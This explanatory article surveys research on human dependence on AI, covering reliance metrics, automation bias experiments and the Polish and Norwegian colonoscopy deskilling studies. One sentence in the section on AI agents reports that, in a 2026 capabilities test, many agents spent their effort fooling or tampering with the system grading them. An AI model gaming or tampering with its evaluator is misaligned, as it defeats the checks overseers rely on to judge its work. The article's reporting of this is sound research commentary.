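# Human dependence on AI: loss of skill, loss of autonomy and how to measure both

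## What dependence, interdependence and autonomy mean

Human dependence on AI is the degree to which people would be worse off if they lost access to the AI systems they use to work, learn or make decisions. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, have made this a practical concern because people use them for work that used to need a trained person, such as drafting a contract, finding the fault in a program or wording a difficult message to a friend. Some researchers expect these users to lose their skills and judgement over time. Others see this as ordinary tool use, like relying on a calculator instead of mental arithmetic. The two groups often misunderstand each other because "dependence" can mean heavy use, misplaced trust, a lost skill or something close to addiction, and a person can have any one of these without the rest.

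### Use, reliance and dependence

A translator who runs every text through an AI system before she starts work is using the system, but this alone doesn't show that she relies on it, because she may throw most of the draft away. She relies on it when she acts on a particular output, for instance by accepting its rendering of a legal clause and sending it to the client. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) treats reliance as behaviour, distinct from the trust that may or may not motivate it. A translator with an hour to her deadline can distrust the system and rely on it anyway. She overrelies if she accepts a wrong rendering, and underrelies if she rejects a correct one and puts in a worse one of her own.

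Dependence describes a person's position over months or years. Someone who checks every line of an AI system's output and never lets an error through is still dependent if she cannot earn a living without the system. Baldwin (1980), in *Interdependence and power*, found two meanings of the word in writing about relations between states. In one, a country depends on whatever affects it. In the other, it depends only on things it would lose a lot by giving up. Baldwin argued for the second meaning, which has the longer history in that field and lets dependence be measured by how much would be lost by ending the relationship, compared with the most likely alternative. He took from the economist Albert Hirschman the observation that a country's gain from trade is the same quantity as the loss it would suffer if trade stopped.

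Alternatives matter as much as benefits. In the sociologist Richard Emerson's theory of power, Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, one party's dependence on another rises with how much it cares about the goals the other helps it reach, and falls as other routes to those goals open up. A translator who can choose among four competing systems depends little on any one of them. She may depend a great deal on AI translation as such. (Baldwin notes the same of trade: a country can need trade without needing any particular partner.)

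Studies of AI users often use looser definitions of dependence. In *Exploring Dependence, Overreliance, and Addiction Related Behaviors*, de Souza Santos, Santos and colleagues (2026) surveyed 119 software practitioners. They define dependence as using a tool routinely at work because it is useful, and do not regard this as a problem in itself. Their definition covers both a developer who would lose an hour a week without the tool and one who could no longer do the job. In *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), young adults linked dependence on chatbots with constant use, delegating tasks for efficiency and a feeling that their abilities were weakening. These answers describe how people experience their habits, but only a test can show whether their abilities have declined.

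### Dependence in both directions

Two parties are interdependent when each depends on the other. Baldwin illustrates this with an example from Norman Angell, in which two men are in a leaky boat far from shore, one rowing and one bailing. If either threw the other overboard, he would drown too. The two sides need not depend on each other equally. In Emerson's scheme, the power of A over B equals the dependence of B on A, so whoever depends less has more power.

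An AI system can depend on people without wanting anything. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) models families of AI systems that share the same trained parameters and computing infrastructure, and can therefore all fail together. Their recovery then depends partly on people restoring them. The model measures dependence in terms of survival and growth, and does not assume that the AI has intentions. It also shows that dependence is unequal in the translator's case. She relies on the system individually, but her leaving would not affect it because it relies on the combined support of the many people who pay for it, power it and repair it.

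Whether people and AI both benefit is a separate question from whether people depend on AI. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) uses the biological definition of mutualism, in which each species does better than it would without the other, and compares people's position with the world before AI. To measure dependence, we need to compare their position with a world from which AI has just disappeared. That world differs from the one before AI if people have changed in the meantime.

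### Skill, agency and autonomy

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, use celestial navigation to argue that losing a skill need not disempower anyone. A sailor who used to steer by the stars and now steers by satellite has lost a skill, but she still chooses the port and reaches it. She depends on the receiver and would be in trouble if it failed in mid-ocean, but she remains in charge of the voyage. Another sailor might keep every navigational skill but stop choosing the port because she agrees to the one an AI system proposes each morning, and a test of seamanship would not detect that change.

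Sharma and colleagues describe someone who values a forest and asks an AI to write her public comment on a plan to clear it. The comment misstates her view. She could have written an accurate one herself, but her action still fails to express what she cares about.

Agency is the capacity to choose actions and bring about intended effects. Autonomy also requires that a person govern herself by values and judgements that are her own. Someone who is highly effective at pursuing aims she acquired through manipulation or pressure has agency but little autonomy. Philosophers usually set two families of conditions for autonomy, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003, revised 2025) labels competency and authenticity. Competency covers rational thought, self-control and freedom from systematic self-deception. *Autonomy by Design* (Buijsman,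 Carter and Bermúdez, 2025) adds the ability to know when one's own judgement, or the tool's, is likely to fail, which matters especially with AI. Radiologists learn to recognise the signs of a bad scan, but AI systems mostly give no such signs, so a user can feel sure when she is wrong.

Authenticity is harder to define. On one influential proposal, a desire is a person's own if she endorses it on reflection. Critics reply that whatever shaped the desire may have shaped the reflection too, and that testing the reflection by further reflection can go on forever. Buijsman and colleagues require only that a person at least be able to notice that her values have shifted. Suppose the translator's sense of good prose shifts over the years towards the AI's. She can judge whether she likes the change if she is able to notice it, but otherwise it happens without her having any say.

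Autonomy also varies from one part of life to another. A smoker who cannot quit may still govern the rest of her life well. Buijsman and colleagues describe a programmer who can no longer write code alone but produces better code with an assistant than she ever did without one. They don't think this is necessarily harmful, since people often give up independence in a task to gain more control over larger goals. They worry much more about losing control of decisions and values. Ibrahim and colleagues would already be concerned about the loss of skill. They argue that the calculator did little damage because it is reliable and arithmetic is a narrow skill, while language models make mistakes and affect reasoning, writing and judgement all at once. As the systems improve, the argument about mistakes weakens, but the one about breadth does not.

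*AI-Mediated Self* (2026) distinguishes material autonomy, which is the real authority to decide and the practical capacity to use that authority, from perceived autonomy, which is the sense of being free. Perceived autonomy is far easier to measure with a questionnaire.

### Ability with and without the AI

Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, defines notation for skill. K0 is a person's unaided ability before a period of AI use, K1 is their unaided ability afterward, and K1 − K0 is the change. Fan proposes testing both with the AI switched off, and including a delay and some unfamiliar problems, so that the score reflects what the person has retained and can apply elsewhere. Assisted performance, Y, is the quality of the work while the person is using the AI. Withdrawal loss is Y minus performance after the AI is removed.

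These invented scores, out of 100, show how the quantities can differ from one another for three translators who have used the same system for a year. Performance on the day of removal is assumed to equal K1.

| Translator | K0 | K1 | K1 − K0 | Assisted performance | Withdrawal loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veteran who still does some texts alone | 80 | 80 | 0 | 90 | 10 |
| Veteran who now only edits AI drafts | 80 | 65 | −15 | 90 | 25 |
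| Beginner | 50 | 60 | +10 | 90 | 30 |

A client who sees only the finished texts cannot tell the three apart. Assisted performance is a joint product, and a strong system can hold it at 90 whether the person behind it is improving, standing still or getting worse. Withdrawal loss is no direct guide to skill erosion either, since the largest loss in the table belongs to the one translator whose skill grew. A little algebra shows why:

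withdrawal loss = (Y − K0) + (K0 − K1)

The first bracket is what the AI added to the person's original ability. The second is skill erosion, which is negative if her unaided ability improved. For the veteran who only edits, the AI added 10 points and erosion accounts for the other 15. The gain and the loss are therefore equal, as Hirschman has them, only for people whose unaided ability has not changed. If it has fallen, the person loses more by giving up the AI than she gained by adopting it.

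The beginner's row also leaves out any learning she missed. If a year of practice without the AI would have taken her to 70, she has missed 10 points of learning even though her score rose. Detecting this requires a comparison with similar people who practised unaided, because a before-and-after test of one person can't show what she would otherwise have learned.

Psychologists distinguished learning from performance long before chatbots. *Learning Versus Performance* (Soderstrom and Bjork, 2015) defines learning as relatively permanent change that supports later recall and use in new settings, and performance as what an observer can measure during or just after practice. Either can change without the other. In a 1930 experiment, Tolman and Honzik put three groups of rats in a maze every day for 17 days. One group always found food at the end, one never did, and one found it only from day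 11. Until then, the third group made as many errors as the unrewarded rats. Once the food appeared, its errors dropped almost at once to the level of the rats that had always been fed, because it had been learning the maze even while its performance didn't show it.

Drilling one thing over and over usually produces better performance during the session than spreading the practice out, but people usually retain more from spread-out practice. Fan argues that if struggle, self-checking and correction are part of how ability forms, an AI system that takes them over can improve people's work while removing the practice that builds their ability. This need not happen, and randomised trials have found both gains and losses in unaided ability.

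### Who does which part of the thinking

According to Fan, the most likely explanation for such mixed results is how the person and the AI divide the mental work, although no trial in the review assigned that division at random. Fan breaks a task into planning, generating, monitoring, verifying and correcting, and asks which of these the person performs. The software's design does not determine this, because a student can click through hints without thinking, and a user who receives a complete answer can check it line by line. The translator exercises different skills when she writes the first draft and the AI checks it for errors than when the AI writes the draft and she checks it.

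AI agents, which carry out a task over many steps without waiting for instructions at each one, can now take over most of that list. Lo and Zhao cite OpenAI's report that it ran roughly 10,000 agents at once in September 2026 on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous problem about the equations of fluid flow. People cannot follow work on that scale step by step, so they are left with setting the goal and judging the result. Judging is hard to delegate safely. In another 2026 exercise at OpenAI, a test of capabilities, much of the activity of some 1,200 agents went into understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) describes users who withdrew from supervising agents after a run of successes, although they were still supposed to supervise them. Only five of the study's 695 incidents show this pattern, so they illustrate how supervision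 can lapse but not how often it does.

A person and an AI can also be more or less tightly coupled. The coupling is tighter when they interact often. Buijsman and colleagues contrast a hospital alert that sounds when a patient may have sepsis with a self-driving system that acts continuously while the driver watches. The coupling is also tighter when each adapts to the other, as when the translator learns to phrase her requests to suit the system and the system stores her glossary and past corrections. Organising work around the AI also tightens the coupling. Ibrahim and colleagues foresee medical departments rebuilding their routines around AI diagnosis and reducing human oversight as they do so.

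Coupling is close to Baldwin's other meaning of dependence, being affected by something, and doesn't indicate how hard that thing would be to give up. A spell-checker responds to every keystroke, yet most writers could do without it, while a specialist database that the translator consults twice a year may be irreplaceable. *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (2026) uses a scheme from earlier research on human-machine teams, in which people in a tightly coupled arrangement can keep control only if they can see what the machine is doing, anticipate what it will do next and steer it.

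### What "voluntary" can mean

Nobody forces the translator to use AI, but she may make that choice in different ways. She may decide afresh with each text, using AI for contracts and translating poems herself. Or she may have decided once, when she set the software to draft everything that arrives, and not have thought about it since. Philosophers disagree about whether a person remains autonomous after freely and knowingly entering an arrangement that restricts her later choices. Some hold that she does, while others hold that the restriction counts against her autonomy however freely she accepted it. Sharma and colleagues take a middle position. They do not treat deference as harmful in itself, but they see more potential for harm when people defer without informed consent or safeguards. Whether deference amounts to a loss is a separate dispute.

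She may also choose under competitive pressure. Once most of her rivals use AI and agencies have cut their rates to match, she can still refuse to use it, but she would lose her clients. Sharma and colleagues expect that people will usually compete against humans working with AI, as she does, before they compete against AI systems working alone. In Emerson's terms, her dependence has grown because she has fewer ways to earn a living without AI, even though she likes the tool no more than before.

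Reduced self-control can also weaken a person's choice. De Souza Santos and colleagues, drawing on earlier research, describe self-control as mostly intact in dependence, partly reduced in overreliance by misplaced confidence, and impaired in addiction. Few of the practitioners they surveyed reported anything like addiction, and those who did mostly described trouble moderating their use or an emotional attachment to the tool.

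## How often people follow the AI, and whether they should

Each time an AI system produces something, its user decides whether to accept it. Experiments on reliance usually isolate one such decision. The participant answers a question alone, sees the AI's advice and then answers again. Psychologists first used this sequence to study how people take advice from one another, and it is now standard in research on AI. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on whether people rely on AI appropriately, and 20 of them asked for an answer both before and after the advice.

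The first answer matters because people often agree with the AI before they see its advice. Suppose the AI recommends one of two renderings of a sentence, and the translator picks it. Unless someone recorded her opinion beforehand, nobody can tell whether the advice changed her mind or matched a choice she had already made. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) therefore measures reliance only when the first answer and the advice differ. Asking people how much they rely on the AI is a weak substitute. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's ratings of their own reliance correlated only moderately (0.425) with how often they took the AI's recommendation.

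### Switch rate and weight of advice

*Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) sets out two measures. The agreement rate is the share of final decisions that match the AI's. The switch rate is the share of initial disagreements in which the person changes to the AI's answer. In an invented example, the translator chooses between renderings 100 times, and her first answer differs from the AI's in 30 cases. She switches in 21 of those 30 and keeps her answer wherever the two already agreed. Her agreement rate is 91% and her switch rate is 70%. The agreement rate is higher mainly because 70 of her answers matched the advice before she saw it.

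A numerical estimate can also move part of the way towards the advice. Weight of advice measures how far it moves:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

The translator expects a job to take 40 hours. The AI estimates 60, and she settles on 55. She has moved 15 of the 20 hours between the two estimates, so her weight of advice is 0.75. A value of 0 would mean she ignored the advice, and 1 would mean she adopted it. (Raees and Papangelis invert the fraction in their appendix, which would give 1.33 here.) The measure becomes erratic when the advice is close to the first estimate. If the AI had suggested 41 hours and she had settled on 43, her weight of advice would have been 3.

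We can't tell from these numbers whether she was right to change her estimate. If the job takes 50 hours, her error shrank from 10 hours to 5, but she would have done better to move only halfway toward the advice. If it takes 40, she should have ignored the advice.

### Over-reliance and under-reliance

To judge whether people rely on the AI too much or too little, researchers need to know the right answers. Suppose that in 20 of the translator's 30 disagreements, she was wrong at first and the AI was right, and that she switched in 15 of them. In the other 10, she was right and the AI was wrong, and she held firm in 4. Schemmer and colleagues use a pair of measures for this:

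relative AI reliance = switches to correct advice / cases where she was wrong and the AI right = 15/20 = 0.75

relative self-reliance = correct answers kept / cases where she was right and the AI wrong = 4/10 = 0.40

The 5 times the translator refused correct advice are under-reliance, and the 6 times she accepted wrong advice are over-reliance. Published rates of over-reliance are hard to compare because researchers divide by different totals. Raees and Papangelis divide by all disagreements, which gives her a rate of 6/30, or 20%. Dividing by the 10 cases in which she could have given up a correct answer gives 6/10, or 60%.

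Researchers also disagree about which cases to count. If the translator and the AI choose the same wrong translation and she keeps it, an older scheme counts this as over-reliance because her final answer follows wrong advice. Schemmer and colleagues' newer scheme leaves the case out because the advice didn't change her answer. According to Raees and Papangelis, ten of the 22 experiments used the older scheme and ten used the newer one.

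Comparing the two measures also shows whether someone can tell good advice from bad. Someone who can't will switch equally often whether the advice is right or wrong. The translator switched 75% of the time when it was right and 60% when it was wrong, so she can tell the difference, but not well.

This check casts doubt on part of Schemmer and colleagues' reading of their own data. They asked 200 people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with advice from a program, and chose the reviews so that the advice was wrong half the time. Participants who saw only the program's verdict had a relative AI reliance of 29.6% and a relative self-reliance of 71.9%, which means they switched to correct advice 29.6% of the time and to wrong advice 28.1% of the time. The researchers took the high self-reliance as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice, but these participants rarely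 changed their minds whether the advice was right or wrong. Another group, who also saw which words had most influenced the verdict, switched in 38.9% of cases when the advice was right and 30.6% when it was wrong. That suggests the highlighted words helped a little, although the rise in relative AI reliance only just reached statistical significance.

### When following the AI is the right policy

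Ideally, a person would follow all correct advice and reject all wrong advice, but they can only do this if they can tell them apart. Schemmer and colleagues accept that if nobody can detect the AI's errors, people get the best results by always following the AI if it performs better than they do on average, and never following it if it performs worse.

Someone who catches some of the AI's errors may still do better by always following it. In her 30 disagreements with the AI, the translator ended up with 19 right answers, 15 by switching to the AI's answer and 4 by keeping her own. If she had followed the AI every time, she would have had 20. Her judgement helps only if the AI errors she catches outnumber the correct AI answers she rejects, and she caught 4 errors but rejected 5 correct answers.

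Doing better than an AI by overruling some of its answers becomes harder as AI systems improve. If the AI is right in 95 out of 100 disagreements, a person who rejects all 5 wrong answers but also 5 correct ones does no better than if she had always followed the AI. Ibrahim and colleagues add that the remaining errors of a more capable system are harder to detect, because its output looks more convincing.

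People in experiments often reject more of an AI's advice than they should. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people with experience of buying or evaluating used cars to judge whether the asking price was reasonable in 16 listings, with advice from OpenAI's language model GPT-5.1. The researchers selected the listings so that the advice was right 75% of the time, as judged by three car experts. Participants were right in 61.8% to 66.9% of cases, depending on how much detail came with the advice, but would have been right in about 75% if they had always accepted it. They rejected the advice in 30.5% of cases, and about two-thirds of those rejections replaced a correct answer with a wrong one.

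Some participants also saw what the model had concluded from the photographs alone and from the technical details alone. The researchers had arranged the listings so that agreement between these two assessments did not indicate whether the advice was right. People who saw both assessments still followed the advice more, and the increase came from listings where the two agreed. They accepted correct advice 74.7% of the time, up from 69.8%, but caught wrong advice 35.8% of the time, down from 41.9%. Their overall accuracy rose slightly, but the increase was too small to rule out chance.

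Mishra and colleagues measure appropriate reliance by the accuracy of the final decision. By that measure, people's reliance can become more appropriate when they accept more from an AI that is usually right, even if they get no better at spotting its errors. Raees and Papangelis reject this use of the term, arguing that someone who accepts everything from an accurate system is merely complying with it, however good the results. The difference matters little to the translator in a single decision, since she wants the right rendering. It matters more over time, because if she accepts everything, her accuracy will match the AI's and will fall if the AI gets worse.

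### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation and disregard information that contradicts it. Researchers first described it in aviation. A high acceptance rate alone does not show automation bias, because people may have had no contradictory information to disregard. The clearest evidence comes from tasks in which the recommendation is wrong and people have the means to notice.

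*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to establish the product's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%. Experience reduced the drop but did not prevent it. The drop probably overstates the harm compared with reading alone, because the correct suggestions may have raised the higher figures.

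Training does not remove the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate AI output critically. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT, which about 70% of them did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six suggestions. That group scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for the group with unaltered suggestions. These averages cover all six cases, so if the errors lowered scores only in the cases that contained them, the drop in those cases was about twice as large. The trial shows that the errors lowered scores, but it had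 no group working without AI, so it can't show whether the physicians would have done better without the system.

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave 359 people seven puzzles in which the answer that first comes to mind is wrong. Two-thirds of the participants could consult a chatbot running on GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, and the rest worked without it. The researchers had secretly instructed the chatbot to give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong one to others. Participants with access consulted it on about half the puzzles. When they did, they followed it 92.7% of the time if it was right and 79.8% if it was wrong.

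The second figure is less alarming than it looks. Participants gave no first answer, so it is not a switch rate, and many people would have given the chatbot's wrong answers anyway. The comparison with the group that had no chatbot is more informative. That group solved 45.8% of the puzzles, while people with access to the chatbot solved 71.0% of those on which it was right and 31.5% of those on which it was wrong. Right advice therefore raised their score by about 25 points, and wrong advice lowered it by about 14. If people kept behaving this way, access to the chatbot would raise their overall score as long as it was right on more than about 36% of the puzzles.

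Shaw and Nave use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny, though they acknowledge that deferring to a statistically better system can be the best choice. Their participants' confidence is harder to justify that way. People with access to the chatbot were 11.7 points more confident in their answers, although about half of its advice was wrong, and their confidence did not reliably fall as they saw more faulty answers. People followed faulty advice more often if they trusted AI more, and less often if they scored higher on a short intelligence test.

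People can get better at rejecting faulty AI advice when they have a bonus and immediate feedback. In a later experiment in the same series, half of the 450 participants received a 20-cent bonus and learned at once whether each answer was right. PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* reports that they rejected faulty advice 42% of the time, compared with 20% without these incentives, so they still accepted more than half of it. Outside the laboratory, people seldom get such quick feedback, and a translator, for example, may never hear that a client was unhappy with a clause.

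### Where these measures stop working

All of these measures need a question with a definite answer, and many questions people ask language models don't have one. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) notes that there may be no objectively correct choice when people ask for personal or moral advice. Even when some answers are better than others, a person can accept only part of an output. Ibrahim and colleagues give the example of a user who is persuaded by the model's argument for a recommendation but does not follow the recommendation. A switch rate would count this as no reliance.

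For text, they propose measuring how much a person changes the AI's draft, for instance by counting edits or comparing the meaning of sentences and paragraphs before and after. This would show how much of the draft she kept, but not how carefully she checked it. A translator who checks every line of a good draft and finds nothing to change gets the same score as one who sends it off unread. To tell them apart, researchers would have to record whether the translator checked the draft, or plant errors and see whether she finds them, and Ibrahim and colleagues suggest both.

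They also suggest judging reliance by its results, so that a person overrelies if she relies on the AI and does not reach her goal. This measure can be used when there is no correct answer to compare against, but it doesn't separate bad judgement from bad luck. Someone who takes sensible career advice from an AI and then loses her job in a recession would count as overrelying, even though she did not rely on the AI too much.

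Reliance is also hard to measure in a conversation, because the AI may have shaped a person's "first answer" before a researcher asks for it. The translator might ask the AI to explain a difficult passage and list possible renderings before she makes her choice. If she then rejects its final recommendation, she may look independent even though every option she considered came from the AI. Ibrahim and colleagues propose tracing how much of the AI's material a user adopts from one turn to the next, and whether early suggestions anchor later decisions. Few researchers have followed reliance over time. Raees and Papangelis found that most experiments measured one-off interactions, and that 20 of the 22 recruited lay people or crowd workers, often for tasks unrelated to their expertise.

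People who use AI agents may never produce a first answer of their own. If the translator has an agent translate a whole manual, lay it out and send it to the client, she never translates any sentence herself. Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance are then undefined, because she has no first answers to sort into right and wrong. Requiring her to translate the manual first would make both measurable, but it would remove her reason for using the agent. Researchers could instead give similar manuals to translators who work without AI, as Shaw and Nave did with their puzzles. That would show the average effect of delegating, but not whether this translator was right to delegate this manual.

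Ibrahim and colleagues' definition of overreliance covers such cases because it also includes handing over a task when one should not. Researchers would then observe whether she delegates the manual, what she checks before it goes out, and whether she steps in when something looks wrong. She makes perhaps three or four such decisions where she used to make hundreds, so each matters more, and researchers have far fewer from which to calculate a rate.

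## Loss of skills that people already have

A translator who accepts AI drafts for a year translates less herself, and her unaided ability may fall. Many professionals fear this. Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* reports a 2026 survey of US health-care workers in which 70% of nurses and 77% of physicians worried about losing skills by relying too much on AI. Such worries don't show that anyone has lost a skill, and few researchers have tested experienced professionals without their AI. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* uses the term never-skilling for a different problem, in which beginners never form a skill.

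### How a practised skill weakens

The simplest cause of skill loss is lack of practice. *Ontological deskilling*, an article on expertise in medicine, describes clinicians who hand a task to an automated system and so lose chances to repeat it, correct their mistakes and consolidate what they know. Their job shifts from doing the task to monitoring it.

People's minds wander when they monitor automation, so monitoring may not be enough to preserve a skill. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) asked airline pilots in a simulator, about every two minutes, what they were thinking about. The pilots spent 20.0% of the time on thoughts unrelated to the flight when the autopilot was flying, compared with 6.9% when they flew by hand without any guidance from the automation.

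People also get less feedback on their own errors. A translator who writes a first draft finds her mistakes when she revises it. If she revises an AI's draft instead, she finds the AI's mistakes and may never learn which passages she would have misread.

A writer who uses AI has little reason to suspect that her own skill has declined, because her finished texts are as good as ever. In Shaw and Nave's study, people solving puzzles became more confident when they had a chatbot, even though about half its advice was wrong. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) cites experiments in which people misjudged what they knew and therefore chose badly which tasks to delegate to an AI.

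None of these steps is inevitable. Airline procedures require pilots to check the flight computer's work, for instance by roughly calculating for themselves where the descent should begin. An AI can even add feedback if a doctor first searches an image herself and the system then marks something she missed.

### Which skills fade fastest

People lose skills they don't use. *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998) combined 189 results from 53 articles and found losses ranging from almost nothing immediately after training to 1.4 standard deviations after more than a year without practice. People lost cognitive skills faster than physical ones.

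Accuracy also fades faster than speed. *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025) draws on 457 reports about skills that involve movement. Without practice, people lost half of their gains in accuracy after about 6.5 months and half of their gains in speed after about 13 months. Someone out of practice may therefore still work quickly but make more mistakes, which makes the decline harder to notice.

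In a 1971 experiment, which Casner and colleagues describe, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to proficiency and tested them again after four months without flying. The pilots could still scan the instruments and handle the controls, but they were significantly worse at remembering procedures, keeping track of the aircraft's position, calculating in their heads and recognising faults. Language models mostly take over cognitive work, so they displace the kind of skills that fade fastest.

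We can't use these findings to predict how quickly professionals who use AI will lose their skills. They come mostly from studies of people who learned a task and then stopped doing it altogether. A veteran translator who uses AI has decades of practice and usually still does some of the work.

### The Polish colonoscopy study

The best-known evidence that AI erodes professional skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor called an endoscopist examines the bowel with a camera. One standard measure of endoscopists' performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma (a growth that can turn into cancer). AI systems can help by marking suspicious spots on the screen.

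*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI system for colonoscopy in late 2021. Their 19 endoscopists had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had 27.6 years of experience on average. After its introduction, the system switched on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in roughly the three months before the introduction with those done on AI-free days in roughly the three months after. They excluded the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after the introduction, to give the doctors time to get used to the system.

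The doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of examinations (226 of 795) before the AI was introduced and 22.4% (145 of 648) afterwards. The fall of 6.0 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it.

Budzyń and colleagues think doctors who get used to AI support become "less motivated, less focused, and less responsible" when they work without it. They cite an eye-tracking experiment in which endoscopists' gaze travelled less far across the image when the AI was on, as though they were waiting for it to mark something. The lead authors told GI & Hepatology News that they had expected a small effect at most, and took the size of the drop as a sign of a real change in behaviour. Brumfiel (2025), a science editor at the US broadcaster NPR, reports that Romańczyk believes the drop is real but admits there were many variables the team couldn't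 control. Romańczyk also thinks the AI improves his own colonoscopies.

### Did the AI cause the fall?

The centres chose AI days and AI-free days by date, so doctors could not save the AI for difficult patients. This makes AI days comparable with AI-free days after the AI was introduced, but the reported fall comes from comparing one season with the next, and other things changed in between.

Results from the days when the doctors used AI give a reason for doubt. With the AI on, the same doctors found adenomas in 186 of 734 examinations, or 25.3%. Withdrawal loss, the gap between assisted and unassisted performance, was therefore only 2.9 points. Splitting this loss as before gives 6.0 points of apparent erosion and an AI contribution of minus 3.1 points, because the doctors detected adenomas in a smaller share of examinations with the AI than they had without it a few months earlier. Yet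 in a meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials cited by Budzyń and colleagues, AI raised detection by 8.1 points.

The 3.1-point shortfall could be due to something that lowered detection on all days, such as a different mix of patients or a heavier schedule. The AI could also have lowered detection on all days by making doctors careless even while it was on. The shortfall could also be due to chance. Budzyń and colleagues also suggest that earlier trials may have overstated the benefit of AI because exposure to it had already made the doctors in those trials worse without it. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, replies that this is hard to support without knowing whether the doctors who worked without AI in those trials had used it before.

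The number of examinations, including those done with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382 between the two periods. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, argued that tired or hurried doctors might have missed more growths. But the doctors' total workload may have risen by less than this, because the count covers only diagnostic colonoscopies. Much of the increase occurred because Poland suspended its screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed appointments for people on the waiting list, so diagnostic patients may have taken the place of screening patients.

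The same suspension may have changed which patients they saw. After the AI arrived, the share of men in the unaided group rose from 38.0% to 45.4%, which should have raised detection because men have more adenomas. The median age fell from 62 to 59, which should have lowered it. After adjusting for age and sex, Budzyń and colleagues still found that the odds of detection were 31% lower. But they didn't know why 37% of the patients had come for a colonoscopy, and people from a waiting list may differ in ways that age and sex don't capture. Zhou considers such differences a major concern, and also found it unclear whether all the later patients without AI had been randomly assigned to that group.

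The fall also varied by centre and by the endoscopist's sex. Detection fell by 12.1 percentage points at the centre with the highest starting rate, 39.7%, and by much less at the two with the lowest. The researchers note that this could be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones. Detection fell from 37.5% to 22.4% among the five female endoscopists and from 25.2% to 22.4% among the 14 men, though the men's fall could easily be chance.

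As Osmani pointed out, three months is also very little time to lose a skill built up over 27 years. The doctors were still practising without AI in nearly half of their examinations in the second period, and the number of unaided diagnostic examinations in the data fell only from 795 to 648. If the AI did cause the drop in performance, changed habits are a much more likely explanation than forgetting.

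van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter with the same title as the study, suggest that doctors might have moved their attention to other parts of the examination, such as exposing the whole bowel wall. They call this skill reallocation and don't consider it harmful in itself. The number of advanced adenomas per examination did stay the same (0.062 before and 0.063 after), which fits their idea. However, the doctors found so few that the study could have missed a large change. In a published reply to this and other letters, Budzyń, Romańczyk and a co-author, Yuichi Mori, described their study as a way of generating hypotheses and called for trials to establish whether the effect is genuine.

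### Studies that found no loss

Mori also worked on a Norwegian trial with a different result. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. They counted examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, so the percentages in the table can be compared within each row but not between the two countries.

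| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither Norwegian group got significantly worse. The less experienced doctors found more polyps while they had the AI. Their later score was also higher than at the start, at 36.3%, largely because three doctors with low detection rates did very few examinations in the last phase. This apparent lasting gain almost disappeared when the researchers adjusted for which doctor had done each examination.

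Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may be temporary. The Polish doctors were switching between days with and without AI, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it by the last measurement. The results may also differ because the experienced Norwegians gained nothing from the AI, and so may not have relied on it enough to lose anything. The trial counted only larger polyps, so it would have missed a decline in spotting tiny ones. Its result for the experienced doctors is also compatible with a fall of about 5 points.

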